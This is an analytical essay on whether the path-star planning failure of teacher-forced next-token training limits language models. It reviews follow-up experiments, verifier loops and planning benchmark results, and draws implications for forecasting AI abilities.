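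Suppose the task needs k such choices in a row and the verifier can check only the final result. Each attempt succeeds with probability (1/5)^k, so the expected number of attempts is 5^k, which is 125 for three choices and 3,125 for five. If the verifier could check each choice as the model made it, the expected number would be 5k, or 25 for five choices.

This is the same kind of exponential search that Bachmann and Nagarajan describe in training. Adding a verifier moves the search to when the model answers, but it is still exponential unless the verifier can judge partial answers.

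The 89% figure also depends on the model's guesses varying. Bachmann and Nagarajan generally trained their models until they fitted the training graphs perfectly, and such a model might be confidently wrong on a new graph. If it gave one branch a probability of 96% and each of the other four 1%, and the 96% branch was correct one time in five, ten attempts would succeed on only about 28% of graphs. Raising that rate would require the verifier to report which branches had already failed, so that the model could avoid them.

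In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview in a loop with a verifier on five hard sets of problems. Their figures allow a rough comparison with blind repetition. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, shown in the last column below.

| Problem set | Single attempt | Rounds in the loop | Solved with the loop | Blind repetition |
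| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld, long plans | 23.6% | 7 | 98.2% | 85% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 12.7% | 7 | 43.6% | 61% |
| Graph colouring | 64% | 10 | 94% | over 99.9% |
| Travel planning | 10% | 10 | 65% | 65% |
| Trip planning, ten cities | 4% | 4 | 15.5% | 15% |

The last column is calculated as if every problem in a set were equally hard. If some are harder than others, blind repetition does worse than the column shows, so its figures are roughly the most that repetition alone could achieve.

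On Blocksworld, the loop did clearly better than repetition alone could have, so the verifier's feedback probably improved the later attempts. On travel planning and trip planning, the loop did about as well as repetition alone could have, and on Sokoban and graph colouring it did worse. Feedback may still have helped on those four sets, since uneven difficulty among the problems could hide its effect. Valmeekam and colleagues say they can't know how o1 uses the feedback, because OpenAI hides the model's intermediate tokens.

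Repeated guessing also gets expensive when the guesses are poor. Four rounds of trip planning on 200 problems cost $535 and solved 31 of them, or about $17 per correct plan.

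## What the result implies for forecasting language model abilities

A forecaster who wanted to turn the path-star result into a ceiling on language models would need four claims, and all of them would have to be true:

1. Training with teacher forcing fails on the path-star task.
2. The same failure affects natural tasks that need lookahead, such as writing a story.
3. Larger models don't escape it.
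4. Later training, such as reinforcement learning, doesn't remove it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan showed the failure in three fairly small models on the path-star task. They conjectured that it extends to story-writing and other natural tasks, but they did not test very large models. In the later FAQ, Nagarajan rejected the claim about later training, at least as a general rule. The ceiling argument depends on that claim, and neither Bachmann nor Nagarajan made the argument.

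### How easily the failure goes away

In two papers, Frydenlund tested how much of the failure comes from teacher forcing and how much from the details of the puzzle.

For the 2024 paper, Frydenlund trained six-layer transformers on 2 million graphs with two to five paths of five nodes each. Frydenlund ran each setup 11 times because success sometimes seemed to depend on luck. Every trial failed in the original format. Every trial succeeded when Frydenlund kept the links of each path in order, shuffled only the paths, and put the question (the centre and the goal) before the graph instead of after it. But all the trials failed when Frydenlund went back to shuffling the links individually, even with the question first.

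When the links stay in order, the node after the centre is always the same distance before the goal in the list, so a model can find it by counting back. Frydenlund later called this a trivial solution. Success with ordered links therefore doesn't show that the models had learned to look ahead, or that shuffling is the whole problem.

Coincidences in the training data also interfered with learning. With 100 possible node numbers and five paths of five nodes, there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ combinations of graph and goal, so a training set of 2 million examples will almost never contain the same graph with two different goals. A model can therefore fit the answers through accidental patterns and never learn that the goal matters. To address this, Frydenlund added copies of each graph with other goals.

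This worked best in an encoder-only model, a network in which every position can draw on all the others, including later ones. A larger version solved the shuffled task in every trial with two, three or five paths, and in 91% of trials with four. Models that read the graph in both directions but wrote the answer from left to right, with ordinary teacher forcing, succeeded occasionally, while decoder-only models, the kind behind most chatbots, never did.

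They did in 2025. Frydenlund trained small decoder-only models on a constant supply of new graphs, up to 100 million examples. This wasn't enough by itself, and the models still failed on graphs of only nine nodes. But several further changes each made the task learnable on small graphs:

- hiding or replacing some of the earlier answer nodes during training
- training on certain branching trees and testing on path-star graphs
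- training the model to rank later nodes of the path as well as the next one
- choosing a goal partway along the path instead of always at its end

The last change lets the model learn the lookups one at a time. In the earlier example, the route to 12 is 17, 5, 77, 30, 12, and finding node 5 takes three lookups back from the goal. It takes one lookup if a training question asks for the route to 77 instead, and two if it asks for the route to 30. The model can still use the Clever Hans cheat for the later nodes, but the cheat no longer stops it from learning to find node 5.

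Frydenlund argues that all the successful changes work by giving the model easier versions of the same problem, and calls the original claim and conjecture "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". This is convincing about the path-star task, because if a slightly more varied set of questions lets standard training succeed, the task is poor evidence that next-token prediction is insufficient. The argument is less convincing about the conjecture, because neither Frydenlund nor Bachmann and Nagarajan tested natural text, though it probably contains lookahead problems of many difficulties, which should help.

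None of Frydenlund's methods kept working as the graphs grew, and even the largest graphs had only five paths or 15 nodes per path. Varying the goal worked in only three of 20 trials when the format was close to the original, with the question last and a fixed training set.

Frydenlund doubts that the task measures planning at all. In one experiment, the model first had to write down the two ends of every path, in pairs. This involves no choice between paths, yet models learned the task in only four of 80 trials. They could list the nodes next to the centre and the nodes at the far ends, but they couldn't match them up. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing a path from shuffled links. That reconstruction is exactly the lookahead that Bachmann and Nagarajan had in mind, so the disagreement is partly about the word "planning". The disagreement still matters for forecasts,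 because a model that is bad at tracing shuffled links could still be good at planning a project.

In another of these experiments, which bears on chain of thought, Frydenlund let models write the nodes of the path in any order before answering. Writing them backwards from the goal would have made the task easy, but the models didn't discover this. So letting a model write intermediate steps doesn't guarantee that it will find useful ones.

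### When the graph is in the model's memory

In the original task, each prompt contains a new graph. Noroozizadeh and colleagues, including Nagarajan, instead had models memorise one very large path-star graph. In some training examples, the model had to name a neighbour of a given node, and together these examples covered every link. In others, it had to give the route from the centre to the end of a given path. The researchers then tested the models on paths whose full routes had never appeared in training.

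Ordinary next-token training now succeeded. In the hardest version, the models trained on the graph's links and, for 75% of the paths, on only the node after the centre. They then predicted that node for the remaining paths with up to 100% accuracy, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Some paths were ten steps long. By the earlier argument about searching through chains of lookups, this should have been nearly impossible.

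How the models stored the graph explains the result. A network represents each node u as a list of numbers, or vector, Φ(u). Memory is usually pictured as a lookup table W, in which the score for moving from u to v is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v). The vectors are arbitrary labels, the score is high only for direct neighbours, and reaching the start of a path takes one lookup per step. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the models' memory was closer to a map. The score is roughly Φ(u)·Φ(v), and the vectors of nodes on the same path point in similar directions. To choose the right branch, the model only has to find the neighbour of the centre whose vector best matches the goal's, which takes one comparison instead of up to ten lookups.

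The map appeared even when the models trained only on single links, with no path-finding examples. When the researchers froze the vectors so the models couldn't rearrange them, the models failed at path-finding. It is still unclear why training produces a map when a lookup table would fit the data just as well, as the researchers acknowledge in the paper's title.

The original failure is hard to generalise from, because the same kind of graph, with the same kind of training, can be easy or nearly impossible for a model to navigate depending on whether the graph was learned beforehand or is given in the prompt. A forecaster might therefore expect models to connect facts they learned well in training more readily than facts given in the prompt.

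Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn against carrying conclusions between graphs given in the prompt and graphs memorized in training, and they reproduced the original failure with graphs in the prompt. Success on their large memorized graphs also depended on showing the models each link in both directions. Their evidence is limited to artificial graphs, and in natural language, models have had mixed results when combining remembered facts without writing out the steps.

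### Open-ended tasks

The best evidence that the cheat matters beyond path-finding comes from Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*. They wanted simple versions of creative work, where there are many good answers and the aim is to produce new ones. They used four tasks:

- **Sibling discovery.** The model has to name two children of the same parent in a graph it has memorised, and then the parent. This loosely imitates a pun, in which "sneakers" connects spies and shoes.
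- **Triangle discovery.** The model has to name three nodes that are all linked to each other in a memorised graph.
- **Circle construction.** The model has to write a scrambled list of links that would join up into a circle.
- **Line construction.** This is the same, except that the links form a line.

A model's score is the share of its outputs that are valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. Adding teacherless training to ordinary training raised the score of Gemma, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, on all four tasks and nearly quintupled it on the two discovery tasks. With ordinary training alone, the model also repeated far more of its training examples.

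In sibling discovery, for example, the sensible method is to choose a parent first and then two of its children. But the parent comes last in the text, so under teacher forcing the model is given both children before it has to predict the parent, and can identify it as the one they share. Once the model has learned this Clever Hans cheat, training does little to teach it to choose the parent first, so it must learn pair by pair which children go together.

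For m parents with n children each, the sensible method needs on the order of m × n examples, and the pairwise method needs on the order of m × n². With 100 parents and 50 children each, that is about 5,000 examples for the sensible method and 250,000 for the pairwise method.

The pairwise method uses data inefficiently, but it works given enough data. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a "data-inefficiency result", in contrast to the "impossibility result" for path-star graphs, and they expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows. A forecaster can therefore expect the inefficiency to increase the amount of data a model needs without limiting what it can eventually learn.

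Nagarajan and his coauthors also ran tests on two sets of news summaries. Larger GPT-2 models with teacherless training wrote slightly more varied summaries of the same quality on one set, but the difference wasn't always noticeable on the other. Summarising isn't very creative, so this is a weak test, but the results show no sign of a fivefold effect in ordinary text.

The little evidence on whether scale helps ordinary training is discouraging. Teacherless training gave small gains or none in a model with 86 million parameters, and large gains in Gemma, which has 2 billion. Its advantage over ordinary training therefore grew with size over this range. But the two models also differed in other ways, and 2 billion parameters is small by current standards.

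### What finished models can do

Scores on planning tests have risen quickly. On the Kambhampati group's disguised Blocksworld problems, the best result rose in 2024 from under 5% for ordinary models to 52.8% for o1-preview.

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports later scores on four PlanBench sets, including disguised Blocksworld. On their own, GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 74.7%. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97%, and its scores varied so little between sets that it must have scored close to that on disguised Blocksworld.

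Progress isn't uniform. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with the paper's method, which expresses problems in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning. With that method, it scored 100% on three of the four sets and over 90% on the other.

These sets differ from the 2024 ones, so the scores don't form a single trend. PlanBench has also been public since 2022, so newer models may have seen its problems in training. Comparisons with conventional planning software are harder to dismiss. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) includes Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro match LAMA, a strong conventional planner, on standard benchmarks.

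*Analysis of Optimality* also connects the two lines of research directly, by treating a Blocksworld problem as a series of path-star problems that change as the blocks move. If that is right, the best models now succeed at a task built from the one GPT-2 failed. Unlike the models in the original experiment, though, they can write a chain of thought before answering.

If all four claims in the ceiling argument were true, finished models should fail tests like these, since a long Blocksworld problem can hardly be solved without some planning. At least one claim must be false. The scores don't show which, but the jump from ordinary models to o1-preview makes the claim about later training the most likely to be false.

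None of this refutes the narrow claim, because no finished model learned under the conditions it covers: teacher forcing alone, paths of one fixed length, the graph in the prompt and no room for intermediate steps. For the same reason, the claim can't be used to predict what a finished model will fail at.

### What a forecaster can still use

Nagarajan's work is more useful for asking where progress will require a lot of resources. He makes some of these points himself, but applying them to forecasts is an inference.

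Bachmann and Nagarajan say that even when a model can learn a task by training to predict the next token, it may learn less efficiently than a model trained to predict several tokens at once. If developers can fix this inefficiency, progress could speed up, although people usually read the finding as bad news for language models. A forecast that only extends current trends in data and computing power would miss this gain. Its size is unknown, because the large effects appeared in artificial tasks and the one test on ordinary text found a small effect.

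Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does right occasionally, so there is little to reinforce when the model almost never succeeds. This suggests that forecasters could measure how often a model succeeds in a thousand attempts, rather than whether it fails. Reinforcement learning can build on ten successes, but a model that never succeeds may first need better examples, easier versions of the task or a different kind of training.

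The hardest tasks to forecast are those whose steps nobody writes down, such as inventing a plot twist. Nagarajan and colleagues do not predict how reinforcement learning or chain of thought would do on their creative tasks, but they point out that these methods aim to improve a single answer, and that it is unclear how to make them reward originality or variety across many answers. They also question whether writing out ideas one by one is an efficient way to search a huge number of possibilities.

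If models do lag behind in creative work, the reason could simply be that developers can automatically reward a correct proof but not a good novel. The training objective needn't be the cause.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the problem is the lack of a way to judge the work, better judges should narrow the gap without any change to next-token training. If the problem is the training objective, a model trained to predict several tokens at once should produce more original work than an otherwise identical next-token model, even with the same judges. Nagarajan's four tasks would be a good first test because they are open-ended, yet a program can check every answer.
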